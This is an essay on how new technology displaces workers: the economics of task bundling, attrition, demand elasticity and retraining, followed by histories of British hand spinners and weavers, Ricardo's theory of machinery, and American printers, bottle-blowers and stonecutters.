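# Workforce displacement by new technology: how roles are lost, how people retrain, and what communities can do

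## How a role disappears and what its holders lose

Technological displacement is the loss of work that follows when a new machine, program or method does what people with a particular skill used to do. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, when powered machinery was spreading through British textile work, and generative AI (software that produces text, images and code on request) has revived the argument. Much of the dispute is about whether an economy will keep providing enough work for everybody. But even in a decade when total employment grows, a fifty-year-old typesetter can find that nobody will pay for typesetting. The economist James Bessen concluded in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may still push workers into new industries that demand new skills.

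### Tasks, roles and occupations

The smallest unit of work is a task, such as reconciling a bank statement or setting a line of type. The United Nations' labour agency, the ILO (2007), defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. In discussions of technological displacement, a role is a job with a particular set of tasks and skills, such as typesetter or Flash developer (someone who built animations and games for a now-defunct browser plug-in). A role is narrower than most occupations, and software development continued as an occupation after the Flash developer role disappeared. An incumbent is someone already working in a role when the new technology arrives.

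Technologies take over tasks, but employers hire and dismiss people for whole jobs, and people often confuse the two. AI exposure, a common measure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that such a measure doesn't show whether a firm will adopt the technology, whether it will give the task to an AI system, or whether any worker will then lose a job.

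Whether a role disappears depends partly on how easily an employer can separate its tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and they model a job with two tasks. If the tasks can be separated at low cost (a weak bundle), AI takes over one and the worker is left with the other. Employment then falls unless buyers want much more of the product. If the tasks cannot be separated this way, AI makes the worker better at the whole job, and the worker stays. Some tasks are hard to separate because they depend on what the worker knows. For example, professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows what each expense was for (Autor and Thompson, 2025, *Expertise*).

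In a related model, Gans (2026, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*) showed that bundling tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. These results are theoretical so far, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence on how AI regroups tasks within real projects remains limited.

### Layoffs, attrition and closed entry

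Layoffs are the visible way for a role to shrink. A displaced worker loses a job because the employer cuts the job itself, regardless of the worker's performance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, limits its main count to workers aged 20 or older who had held the job for at least three years and lost it because their plant or company closed or moved, there was a lack of work, or their position or shift was abolished. By that definition, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs from 2023 through 2025. Abolished positions and shifts accounted for about 44 percent of them, according to *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps* in the trade publication Distribution Strategy. An employer may abolish a position because of a new program, a merger or a bad year, and the categories do not separate these causes,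 so the figure does not show how many people were replaced by machines.

Attrition is a quieter way to shrink a workforce, in which the employer does not replace people who quit or retire. Ordinary turnover gives employers a lot of room to do this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put American quits in December 2025 at 3.2 million, compared with 1.8 million layoffs and discharges. But those figures cover the whole economy, and attrition may be slowest in declining roles, where employers most need it. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, reasoned that older workers have an incentive to stay in a declining occupation because they have built up skills that pay only there.

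Closed entry means that employers stop taking beginners. They end apprenticeships and trainee posts, and young people who expect the role to disappear apply elsewhere. Closed entry usually accompanies attrition, though an employer can also close entry while filling vacancies with experienced people from other departments. It harms people who would have joined, but displacement statistics don't count them because nobody loses a job this way.

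The workforce of a shrinking occupation tends to age faster than that of other occupations. Autor and Dorn found that the average age of workers across 330 American occupations rose by 3.3 years between 1980 and 2005. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years, mostly because the share of workers under 30 fell. This correlation does not show how much of the change came from firms that stopped hiring young people and how much from young people who chose other work.

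### When higher productivity adds jobs and when it removes them

If a role has 1,000 workers and a new tool doubles each worker's output, 500 workers could supply the amount customers bought before. But if competition passes the whole saving on to customers and the price halves, customers will buy more, and the number of jobs will depend on how much more.

Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen sets out the arithmetic. Employment equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker. With an elasticity ε that stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power ε, while doubled output per worker divides the labour needed for each sale by 2. So:

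workers needed = 1,000 × 2^ε ÷ 2

The same tool can cut jobs or add them, depending on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 41 percent, too little to offset the labour saved, and about 707 workers remain. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and employment grows to about 1,414. At exactly 1, the extra sales offset the labour saved and all 1,000 workers stay.

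The elasticity of demand also changes over a product's life. In Bessen's example of cloth, almost anyone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy draperies only once cloth is cheap. While most possible uses are still too expensive, each price cut opens up many new ones and demand is elastic. Once people have most of the cloth they want, a further cut adds little to sales. An industry can therefore add workers for decades and then shed them, even though productivity rises throughout. Bessen finds this pattern in American textiles, steel and car making. A long record of job growth is thus poor evidence that a role will survive the next improvement in productivity.

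The calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold. A firm that faces little competition can keep the saving and leave its price unchanged, in which case sales do not grow. More important, the calculation assumes that technology makes workers more productive rather than replaces them. Bessen thinks outright replacement has been rare, and he may well be right about past machinery. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states more generally that cheaper output expands an occupation when demand responds strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the work.

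*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions, and shows what can happen when the second half of that condition fails. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts 414 extra jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people had work. Reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of those and layoffs for 8.6. The rise in unemployment nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and above. These results come from a simulated economy and are not forecasts, but they are a reason not to treat an elasticity of 1 as a safe threshold.

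### Why speed matters

In the earlier case, 707 of the 1,000 jobs remain. If 5 percent of the workforce leaves each year and the employer replaces nobody, 950 people are left after one year, about 903 after two, and 707 after 6.8 years. A change that takes seven years or longer can therefore happen without layoffs.

If the same change happens over two years, only 97 or 98 people will have left by the end. The employer will have about 195 more workers than it needs, and layoffs will begin. Over ten years, the role would shrink by about 3.4 percent a year, which is slower than people leave. The employer would still need about sixteen newcomers in the first year, so the role would stay open to beginners.

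The 5 percent is the least certain figure in this calculation, because people quit when they have somewhere to go, and specialists don't if every employer who needs them is cutting back at once. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) fitted a model to American evidence on routine jobs, those that follow rules a computer can execute, and estimated that only 2.7 percent of workers move into unaffected work each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, the fall from 1,000 to 707 would take about thirteen years, and half of the original workers would still be in the disrupted jobs after 25 years.

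### Why incumbents lose when later entrants do not

General skills, such as reading, arithmetic and turning up prepared, are worth about the same to any employer. Specific skills are worth more in one firm, occupation or set of tasks than elsewhere. Becker (1994) gave the distinction between general and specific training its standard form in *Investment in Human Capital*, a chapter from the 1960s, with mainly firms in mind. Later work focused more on tasks. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson scored American jobs on four basic skills and compared the jobs that displaced workers lost with the ones they found. Wage losses were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation as such. A bookkeeper who moves from a shipyard to a hospital's accounts office changes industry but still uses her bookkeeping skills, which she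 would not do as a hospital porter.

An experienced worker's wage is partly a return on specific skills, often acquired over years of low trainee pay. When the role disappears, the worker loses that part of the wage and can earn only what their general skills are worth. A 20-year-old has no such specific skills to lose and has more years to profit from new ones. Suppose retraining costs 30,000 dollars in fees and lost earnings and raises pay by 3,000 dollars a year. Ignoring interest, a worker needs ten years to recover the cost. That makes retraining a good investment for a 25-year-old, but a 58-year-old would probably retire before breaking even. Older workers who decline to retrain have sometimes correctly judged that it would lose them money.

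*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census data on American men to compare how generations responded to new technology. After 1900, older and younger workers moved to a similar extent into the occupations that new manufacturing technology favoured. After 1980, the growth of occupations that relied on information technology came entirely from the young. Adão and colleagues attribute this to the growing occupations' tasks, which were less similar to those of other jobs in 1980 than in 1900. In their model, the difficulty existing workers have in moving also keeps labour scarce in the growing occupations, which raises wages there and attracts more young workers. The economy therefore adjusts largely as one generation replaces another.

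New work, meaning tasks and job titles that did not exist before, employs people again after automation, but it requires novel expertise, the kind that holders of vanishing roles are least likely to have. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, and that such work pays more because the expertise it requires is novel and scarce. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) found that people who started out in occupations that later shrank had lower cumulative earnings, but that their children's occupations depended much less on that starting point.

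A role can grow while the people already in it lose pay. Autor and Thompson argue that expertise both raises a job's pay and limits who can do it. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, less expert workers can do the rest, so employment rises and the wage falls. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of American stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Accounting clerks lost mostly their simpler tasks, and their jobs became fewer but better paid. These averages do not track individual workers, and Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerk jobs may have declined simply because customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Still, an inventory clerk who had spent years learning tasks that a computer then took over could keep his job but lose a good part of his wage. *Job Transformation,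 Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) likewise concludes that a change in a job's tasks can produce large gains for some workers and large losses for others.

### What a community can offer

A community here is any group that can organise help for its members, such as a town, a union, a professional society, a research field or a group of employers. A union can bargain over how fast an employer cuts jobs. A professional society usually cannot, but it may be the first to know which related specialities are short of people.

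Information is the cheapest form of help, and it is most useful before people commit themselves. Advance notice of a closure lets workers look for new jobs while they are still being paid, and accurate information about a declining trade can keep school-leavers from training for it. Training is meant to replace the specific skills that have lost their value. Sector programmes, one form of training, design courses with employers in a single growing industry, screen applicants and place them in jobs there.

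Income support gives displaced workers time, through unemployment benefit, severance pay or an early pension. Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If it covers half, somebody who used to earn $30 an hour and now earns $20 receives another $5 an hour while the payments last. Placement means finding a vacancy and bringing the worker and employer together. In Sweden, job security councils, which employers fund under collective agreements, advise and support laid-off workers.

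The remaining way to help workers is to control how fast the change happens. The familiar example is an agreement to cut jobs only by attrition, which protects current workers but closes the role to newcomers, who have no part in the agreement. Governments can also slow adoption through taxes. For the automation of routine jobs in the United States, Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on the new technology from 1985 to 1995, then phased out. In their model, this turns a welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent for the affected workers into a gain of up to 1 percent. They find no benefit from slowing invention itself, which would give up output that a temporary tax mostly preserves. They would prefer to pay the affected workers directly instead of taxing the technology, but a government would first have to distinguish those workers from people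 who lost jobs through ordinary business turnover, which may be costly.

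## 1770–1850: hand spinners, hand-loom weavers and the first theory of machinery

A booklet published in 1780 proposed a tax on the new spinning machines. The historian Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, thinks it may have been the first proposal to tax machines that replace workers. The machines replaced hand spinners, mostly women and children, who spun wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel at home. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain did this around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, which probably made spinning the largest employment outside farming.

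### The end of hand spinning

Few of these women would have called themselves spinners by occupation. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes the work as intermittent. Women stopped spinning at harvest and took it up again in winter, and a local dealer supplied the fibre and paid them by the piece. The money was modest, but it mattered to a family living on a farm labourer's wage, and in some months there was nothing else to earn.

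In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, needed 2,000 hours in 1780. A larger mule needed 1,000 around 1790, and power-assisted mules needed 300 around 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). To match the labour cost of the power-assisted mules, a woman at a spinning wheel would have had to accept less than a hundredth of a mill hand's hourly pay. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed.

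In the 1790s, mill jobs paid about twice what hand spinning had, but there were far fewer of them. The mills stood by the rivers of the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, too far away for a labourer's wife in Suffolk. Early mill owners wanted many women and children and few men, so a family that moved for the wife's job could lose the husband's. Many owners took on parish orphans instead. According to Schneider, the new textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population by the 1851 census, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

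Nobody counted the unemployed in this period. Schneider therefore compares what observers wrote about women's work in particular places, mainly in Arthur Young's travel surveys from around 1770 and in the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government inquiry into the poor laws in 1834. Of these parishes, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40 percent had women spinning around 1770, and only one was short of work. In 1834 none of these places reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

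The comparison probably overstates the machines' effect, because grain farms were also hiring fewer women by then. The timing is uncertain too. Schneider's working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the first effects to the 1780s, but Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places without steady work. Still, in 1834 several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which is hard to explain if the loss was minor.

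Acemoglu and Johnson take a milder view of the spinners' fate. They follow the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners and that weaving had room for the rest. That may be true of Lancashire but can't be true of the country as a whole, because hand-weaving of cotton added only about 132,000 jobs between 1788 and 1820, most of them in the north-west.

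Families who lost their income from spinning fell back on poor relief, which each parish paid out of local taxes, and contemporaries blamed the loss of spinning work for much of the rapid rise in its cost. Rioters smashed spinning machines in 1779, and Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire the following year, but Humphries and Schneider find that the national government took no action. After 1834 officials made half-hearted efforts to move families to the factory districts. Humphries and Schneider argue that the loss of spinning work also made wives depend on husbands whose wages could not yet support a household.

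### How cheap yarn made the hand-loom weaver

Machine-made yarn still needed somebody to weave it. Bythell (1969), in *The labour force*, points out that cotton hand weavers did not exist as a distinct group before the 1770s. Hand-spun cotton was usually too weak for the warp, the threads stretched lengthwise on a loom, so weavers had used linen for the warp and woven cotton across it. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, a water-powered spinning machine, made cotton warp strong enough for all-cotton cloth.

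People could learn to weave plain cloth quickly, at home, with little equipment. The economic historian William Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, reports that the pay drew so many labourers off the land that farmers had to raise wages. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver is supposed to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week, though that figure comes from later recollection and is probably too high. The estimates below, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce from the statistician George Wood, show how the number of weavers rose and then collapsed.

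| Year | Hand-loom weavers in cotton | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2018) argues that the golden age brought about its own end, because high earnings made it worth paying an inventor for even a poor machine that saved weavers' labour. Suppose a crude power loom halves the labour in a piece of cloth but adds 12 shillings a week in other costs. If weavers earn 16 shillings a week, the loom saves 8 shillings in wages and loses 4 overall, but if they earn 40, it saves 20 and gains 8. Manufacturers could therefore start using less efficient looms, which were cheaper to develop, sooner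 than they would have if weavers' earnings had stayed low.

Allen's case is only as good as its model of what weaving would have cost by hand and by power. He has made a similar argument about spinning machines, but Humphries and Schneider (2019) dispute its premise in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, finding that hand spinners' pay did not rise during the eighteenth century. The premise is better supported for weaving, because several independent witnesses describe a prosperous trade in the 1790s.

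According to Wood's figures, a hand-loom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820 and 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820. Weavers tried to make up for the lost earnings by working longer hours, perhaps 14 to 16 a day by the 1830s.

The power loom, to which Acemoglu and Johnson tie this collapse, spread too late to explain the early part of it. Weavers were already petitioning Parliament about their wages in 1808, when nearly all cotton was still woven by hand. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers. The early fall must have had more to do with the many newcomers to the trade and the wars with France, which closed export markets. Power looms did their damage later, as their number rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to at least 100,000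 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man working by hand at home.

### Who left the loom and who stayed

The number of hand-loom weavers stayed at about 240,000 through the 1820s while their pay kept falling. Employers could not restrict entry to the trade, because a family needed only a loom and some yarn. According to Hansard, the printed record of Parliament, one speaker in a Commons debate said that poverty forced weavers to put their children to the loom at eight to ten years old. Low pay therefore brought more workers into the trade, which lowered pay further.

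Young weavers were the first to leave. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on a government inquiry in 1840, believed that young men were either earning better wages or abandoning the trade. In the passage Cunningham quotes, he felt most sorry for the many old weavers who had stayed in hope of better times.

Historians disagree about why hand-loom weavers stayed in the trade. David Landes attributed it to obstinacy, since weavers at home, unlike mill hands, chose their own hours. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, was more sympathetic to the same motive. He described a household that worked together, could talk or sing at the loom and ate when it chose, and he noted that people had once seen mills as a kind of workhouse for pauper children.

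Before the 1820s, though, weavers had few factory jobs to refuse. Cotton factories added a total of 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, when there were 240,000 hand-loom weavers. Weavers could have had more choice once the mills expanded. But women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, and a fifty-year-old weaver who never entered a mill may never have been offered a job in one.

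Between 1831 and 1847 hand-loom weaving lost 187,000 people, about 9 percent a year, which is too fast for retirement alone to explain. Cotton factories added 90,000 jobs in those years. Even if former weavers had taken every one of them, more than half of those who left the trade must have found other work, stopped working or died. Thompson thought poverty had killed many of them early. Other historians reject this claim, and the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* notes that surprisingly little archival work has tested it.

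### Petitions, machine breaking and inquiries

The weavers asked most often for a legal minimum wage. On 19 May 1808 George Rose moved for leave to bring in a bill to set the least a master could pay for a given quantity of cloth, but he gave up the same day. He said that masters as well as weavers wanted the bill, but that he did not believe in the principle himself. According to Hansard, Davies Giddy replied that wages had once been too high and had drawn too many people into the trade, and that a minimum would encourage parents to raise even more children as weavers. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said that a minimum would create no more work and that masters would keep only their best men.

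Giddy was probably right that the trade was overcrowded, but nobody in the debate proposed limiting entry or helping anyone leave, which would have met his objection. Weavers struck that year, and a meeting at Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill about its members' sufferings. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* reproduces it. In 1809 a petition from Lancaster for a minimum wage met the same opposition. An Act for settling disputes between masters and weavers had already failed, and so had an attempt to fix it in 1804. In 1813 Parliament repealed the old law that let magistrates set wages. Cunningham records that petitioners from Bolton and other Lancashire towns had asked it not to.

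By then some workers had turned to breaking machines. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Stocking knitters there smashed frames of a kind they had used for generations, in protest at low pay and at masters who used the frames to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms in 1812. The government sent troops, and Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. The word Luddite now means somebody with an irrational fear of technology, which fits none of these groups well.

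The weavers' own rising came in 1826, after a financial crisis had cut off orders and food prices had jumped. Hand-loom weavers in east Lancashire earned between 5 and 8 shillings a week if they had work. From 24 to 27 April, crowds went from mill to mill destroying power looms and, by the Open University's account, meant to leave other property alone. Ministers had refused relief, arguing that employers would respond by cutting wages further. The argument had some basis, since many parishes were already topping up weavers' wages, but the refusal left hungry people with nothing.

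Parliament preferred to hold inquiries. In 1827 a Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom listed the move from hand to power looms among the reasons some districts had more workers than work. Its report has since been reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*. In 1834 three petitions arrived from Bolton, one signed by ten thousand people, one by magistrates and clergy, and one by forty-five manufacturers. According to Hansard, the petitioners wanted a committee of inquiry and suggested local boards as a form of relief. A Commons committee took up the question and supported regulating wages, as John Maxwell reminded the House in July 1837.

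The government did not act on that advice, and a royal commission began work instead. In December 1837 John Fielden brought the House a petition with a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester, 3,274 people who lived on the earnings of 1,740 looms. One of the commissioners concluded that the weaver's best friends were those who would help him move to another industry. The advice was sensible, but no scheme to carry it out followed the commission's final report in 1841. By then many of the younger weavers had already moved to other industries on their own.

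### The compensation argument and Ricardo's reversal

The members of Parliament who turned the weavers down could draw on economic theory as well as self-interest. The theory, which economists later called the compensation argument, was that machines make up for the jobs they destroy. David Ricardo stated it most clearly, after he had stopped believing it, at the start of "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

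Suppose a machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, and people buy only twice as many. The stocking trade then needs only half its workers. (If the price falls to a quarter, the elasticity of demand is 0.5.) But the capital that paid the other half still exists, and its owner will want a return on it, so he will hire people to make something else. He will find buyers, because people's desire for comforts has no limit. Meanwhile stockings are cheaper, so a worker on the same wage can buy more. On this reasoning, the only harm is the inconvenience of changing jobs.

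As late as 1819, Ricardo told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that what happened to the weavers changed his mind, since he entered Parliament that year and sat on a committee on the poor laws. The evidence is circumstantial, and he argues from a hypothetical example in his chapter on machinery.

In that case a capitalist runs a business that makes food and other necessities. His capital is £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is a stock of necessities that supports his workers through the year, in effect a wage fund. He makes a 10 percent profit, or £2,000.

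In an ordinary year he pays out £13,000 in wages, and the workers spend it on his stock. By the end of the year they have produced new goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of these himself and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. Ricardo calls the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

The following year the capitalist sets half his workers to building a machine and still pays £13,000 in wages. The other half make necessities worth £7,500, half the usual amount, and the finished machine is worth another £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000 of necessities, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. His capital is still £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in necessities.

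In the third year the owner can hire only £5,500 worth of labour. At unchanged wages, 577 of every 1,000 workers lose their jobs. The rest, using the machine, need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods to restore the wage fund and pay the owner's £2,000 profit. He is as well off as before, but the gross produce, on which employment depends, has halved. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

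The arithmetic is sound, but the jobs disappear because the owner pays for the machine out of the wage fund, the stock of goods set aside in advance for wages. A barn with the same cost and profit would have put the same people out of work. The example also depends on the doctrine that wages come from such a fund, which most economists had given up by the end of the nineteenth century.

Ricardo limited the claim. He wrote that he had imagined a sudden invention, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded from new savings rather than from money already paying wages. Cheaper goods also let the owner save more out of the same £2,000 and hire again. If the machine raises output enough to keep the gross produce from falling, nobody need lose work, and Ricardo expected every class to gain.

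Cotton looks like that favourable case. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and the combined number of hand-loom weavers and factory workers grew from 168,000 in 1788 to 366,000 in 1820. Output and employment both rose, but the weavers were still ruined. Ricardo was right that machinery could injure workers, but his mechanism does not explain the weavers' injury. His model does not account for a woman who lived a hundred miles from the nearest mill or a man too old to start again.

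The compensation argument was also weak over one working life. Clothing was only a small part of a worker's budget, so cheap cloth freed little money for other purchases. Estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1815 and 1851 range from 21 to 51 percent, depending mainly on the price index, but most series show little gain before the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new work, which might have re-employed people, became widespread only after about 1850.

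Ricardo still did not oppose machinery. He argued that if a state discouraged it, owners would take their capital abroad. That capital would then employ nobody at home, whereas even a highly mechanised factory needs some workers. A country that refused machines would also have to trade goods that took two days to make for foreign goods that took one. He repeated his opposition to restricting machinery in the Commons on 30 May 1823, when hand weavers from Stockport petitioned for a minimum wage and complained about machinery. According to Hansard, he said that machines reduced the demand for labour generally, but that he would not tolerate a law against them, and that workers could help themselves with more forethought and prudence.

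Capital flight is a serious objection to a ban, or to a heavy tax in only one country, but a much weaker objection to compensating the people the machine makes worse off. The member who presented the Stockport petition had said that the weavers were also asking for compensation, a request he said raised a question "of great extent and difficulty". Ricardo did not address that question in his recorded reply.

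## 1880–1940: typesetters and telephone operators

When machines took over typesetting in the 1890s, American printers largely won the power to keep newcomers out of their trade and first claim on the new machines, and their trade fared well. Hand-loom weavers had neither advantage with the power loom. Telephone operators, who began to lose work to the dial telephone around 1920, also lacked the printers' influence. Most of them were young women who stayed in the job for only a few years.

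### The Linotype

In 1887 compositors, who set type for printing, worked much as they had in the sixteenth century. They picked metal letters one by one from a case, lined them up, and sorted them back into the case after printing. With the Linotype, a compositor typed on a keyboard while the machine lined up small brass moulds and cast a whole line of text from molten metal.

In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, the economist George Barnett (1926) estimated how many jobs the Linotype could have destroyed. A hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a unit of area based on the size of the type) and a Linotype operator 4,000 to 6,000, so Barnett counted each operator as equal to four compositors. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904, enough to do the work of 30,000 compositors. Many machines ran for two or three shifts,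 which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked about eight hours a day, while compositors had worked ten, which lowers it to 36,000. Since the machines needed about 11,000 operators, some 25,000 compositors would have lost their work if the amount of typesetting had stayed the same.

The actual loss was far smaller. Fifteen New York offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895 cut their printers from 1,512 to 968, fewer than two for each machine. The full loss may have been larger, because there is no later figure for the 396 substitutes who had filled in for absent printers in these offices. The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when a business depression coincided with the fastest spread of the machines. According to Barnett, growing demand after 1897 more than made up for the labour saved.

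Much of that demand came from newspapers, which competed by adding pages. The extra pages made more work for compositors, whereas larger print runs would have made more work only at the press. Publishers also stopped buying ready-made columns, which they had used to avoid the cost of setting type by hand. Nobody seems to have counted, but printers and publishers generally believed that offices that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

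Printers who stayed in the trade gained shorter hours. In the ten largest American cities, a Linotype operator in 1904 earned slightly more for eight hours' work than a hand compositor had earned for ten in 1891. Publishers readily accepted the shorter day because they needed the most typesetting in the last hours before printing, and the machines made spare capacity cheap then. But operators found the work more exhausting.

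The men who lost their trade were mostly older compositors who had set nothing but plain text for years and could not work the machine fast enough. Some moved to small towns that had no Linotype yet, and others gave up printing. Barnett could not say how many there were or what they earned afterwards, so his favourable verdict applies mainly to the printers who stayed.

### Why the printers claimed the machine

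In 1888, when North America had fewer than 100 typesetting machines, the International Typographical Union's convention voted to recognise them and to seek to have union members operate them at the same pay as hand compositors. The following year it made a binding rule that only trained printers could run the machines. Members were reluctant at first, and in 1890 the convention had to urge them to learn to use the machines.

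The union's leaders thought it was futile for hand compositors to compete with the machine. Its president, William Prescott, told the 1894 convention that they would have to accept pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, and that almost any unskilled job would then give them a better living. Some displaced men competed anyway, by forming partnerships that set type below the union's rate or by starting small cooperative newspapers. A few of these newspapers earned them a living with the help of sympathetic townspeople.

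Unions that claimed the machine for their members also had to train them to use it. Local unions agreed "learners' scales" with employers, which let a printer practise for a limited time at reduced pay, and several of the larger unions bought or rented machines for their members. In most places employers agreed to keep their existing printers as operators rather than bring in experts from other cities, which would have left local men without work.

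Part of this protection disadvantaged apprentices, who learned the Linotype faster than older men did. The union wanted to keep the new jobs for displaced compositors, so it barred apprentices from the machine for most of their training, and until 1903 it let them do little more than practise on it in the last weeks or months. The union paid no unemployment benefit, but it had long expected members with regular jobs to share work with those who had none, and in several cities it limited everyone to five days a week.

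Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength for the outcome. One of the federation's organisers said that without the union, employers would have hired typists to run the machines. Barnett disagreed, because employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, also chose printers, as did employers abroad. A Linotype cost about the same to run however much it produced, so a fast and accurate operator was worth a printer's wage.

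The labour economist John Commons thought the union had kept out women who could have learned the machine in three months. In 1904 women made up about 5 percent of machine operators in the United States and Canada, although they had been about 15 percent of American printers and compositors in 1900. Barnett thought the low share showed that employers had no use for cheaper labour, but union exclusion of women would also explain it. The hiring choices of non-union offices are better evidence for Barnett's view. The union probably did not force employers to hire printers against their interest, but it gave printers the chance to show they were the best operators available.

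### Bottle-blowers and stonecutters

The glass-bottle blowers had an equally strong union and did much worse. In 1905 the United States had about 9,000 hand blowers, and another 1,000 skilled men worked semi-automatic machines. Michael Owens, himself a bottle-blower, invented the machine that ruined their trade. The machine sucked molten glass from the furnace and formed the bottle without skilled help. In 1906 the Owens company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand.

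The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association had accepted the semi-automatic machines and found places on them for some of its members. That approach did not work with the Owens machine, because its attendants earned 20 cents an hour when a blower earned about seven dollars a day, and there were too few of these jobs to matter. From 1909 the union accepted large cuts in the piece rates for bottles that the machine could also make. The cuts kept a few hand factories open a little longer, but Barnett found no appreciable effect on the number of blowers who lost their trade.

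The union could have done more to limit entry to the trade. Employers paid apprentices half a journeyman's rate for much the same work, so they wanted as many as possible. In 1907, when 9,627 men worked in union factories and labour was short, the union let employers take one apprentice for every ten men instead of one for every fifteen. Two years later the workforce had fallen to 7,005. Barnett thought that reforming apprenticeship earlier would have kept a thousand or more men out of a shrinking craft.

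By 1924 about 1,000 hand blowers remained. Both the machines and Prohibition, which had cut bottle production by a quarter, contributed to the decline. Those still working earned about seven dollars a day, the same as in 1907, while most American workers' wages had more than doubled.

Stonecutters fought the planer, a machine that smoothed and shaped building stone. The Chicago union stopped every planer in the city on 1 June 1899, and they stayed idle until after a building strike the following year. Elsewhere, local unions limited the number of planers or refused stone that planers had cut. Contractors moved work to the quarries and to non-union men, and by 1915 probably half of the stonecutters had lost their place in the trade. Those who remained kept their wages roughly in line with similar trades because other building unions backed them. Barnett concluded that unions had protected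 the pay of the remaining hand workers much better than they had protected the number of jobs.

| Machine | Hand workers that one operator could match | Use of the old skill on the machine | Effect on skilled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
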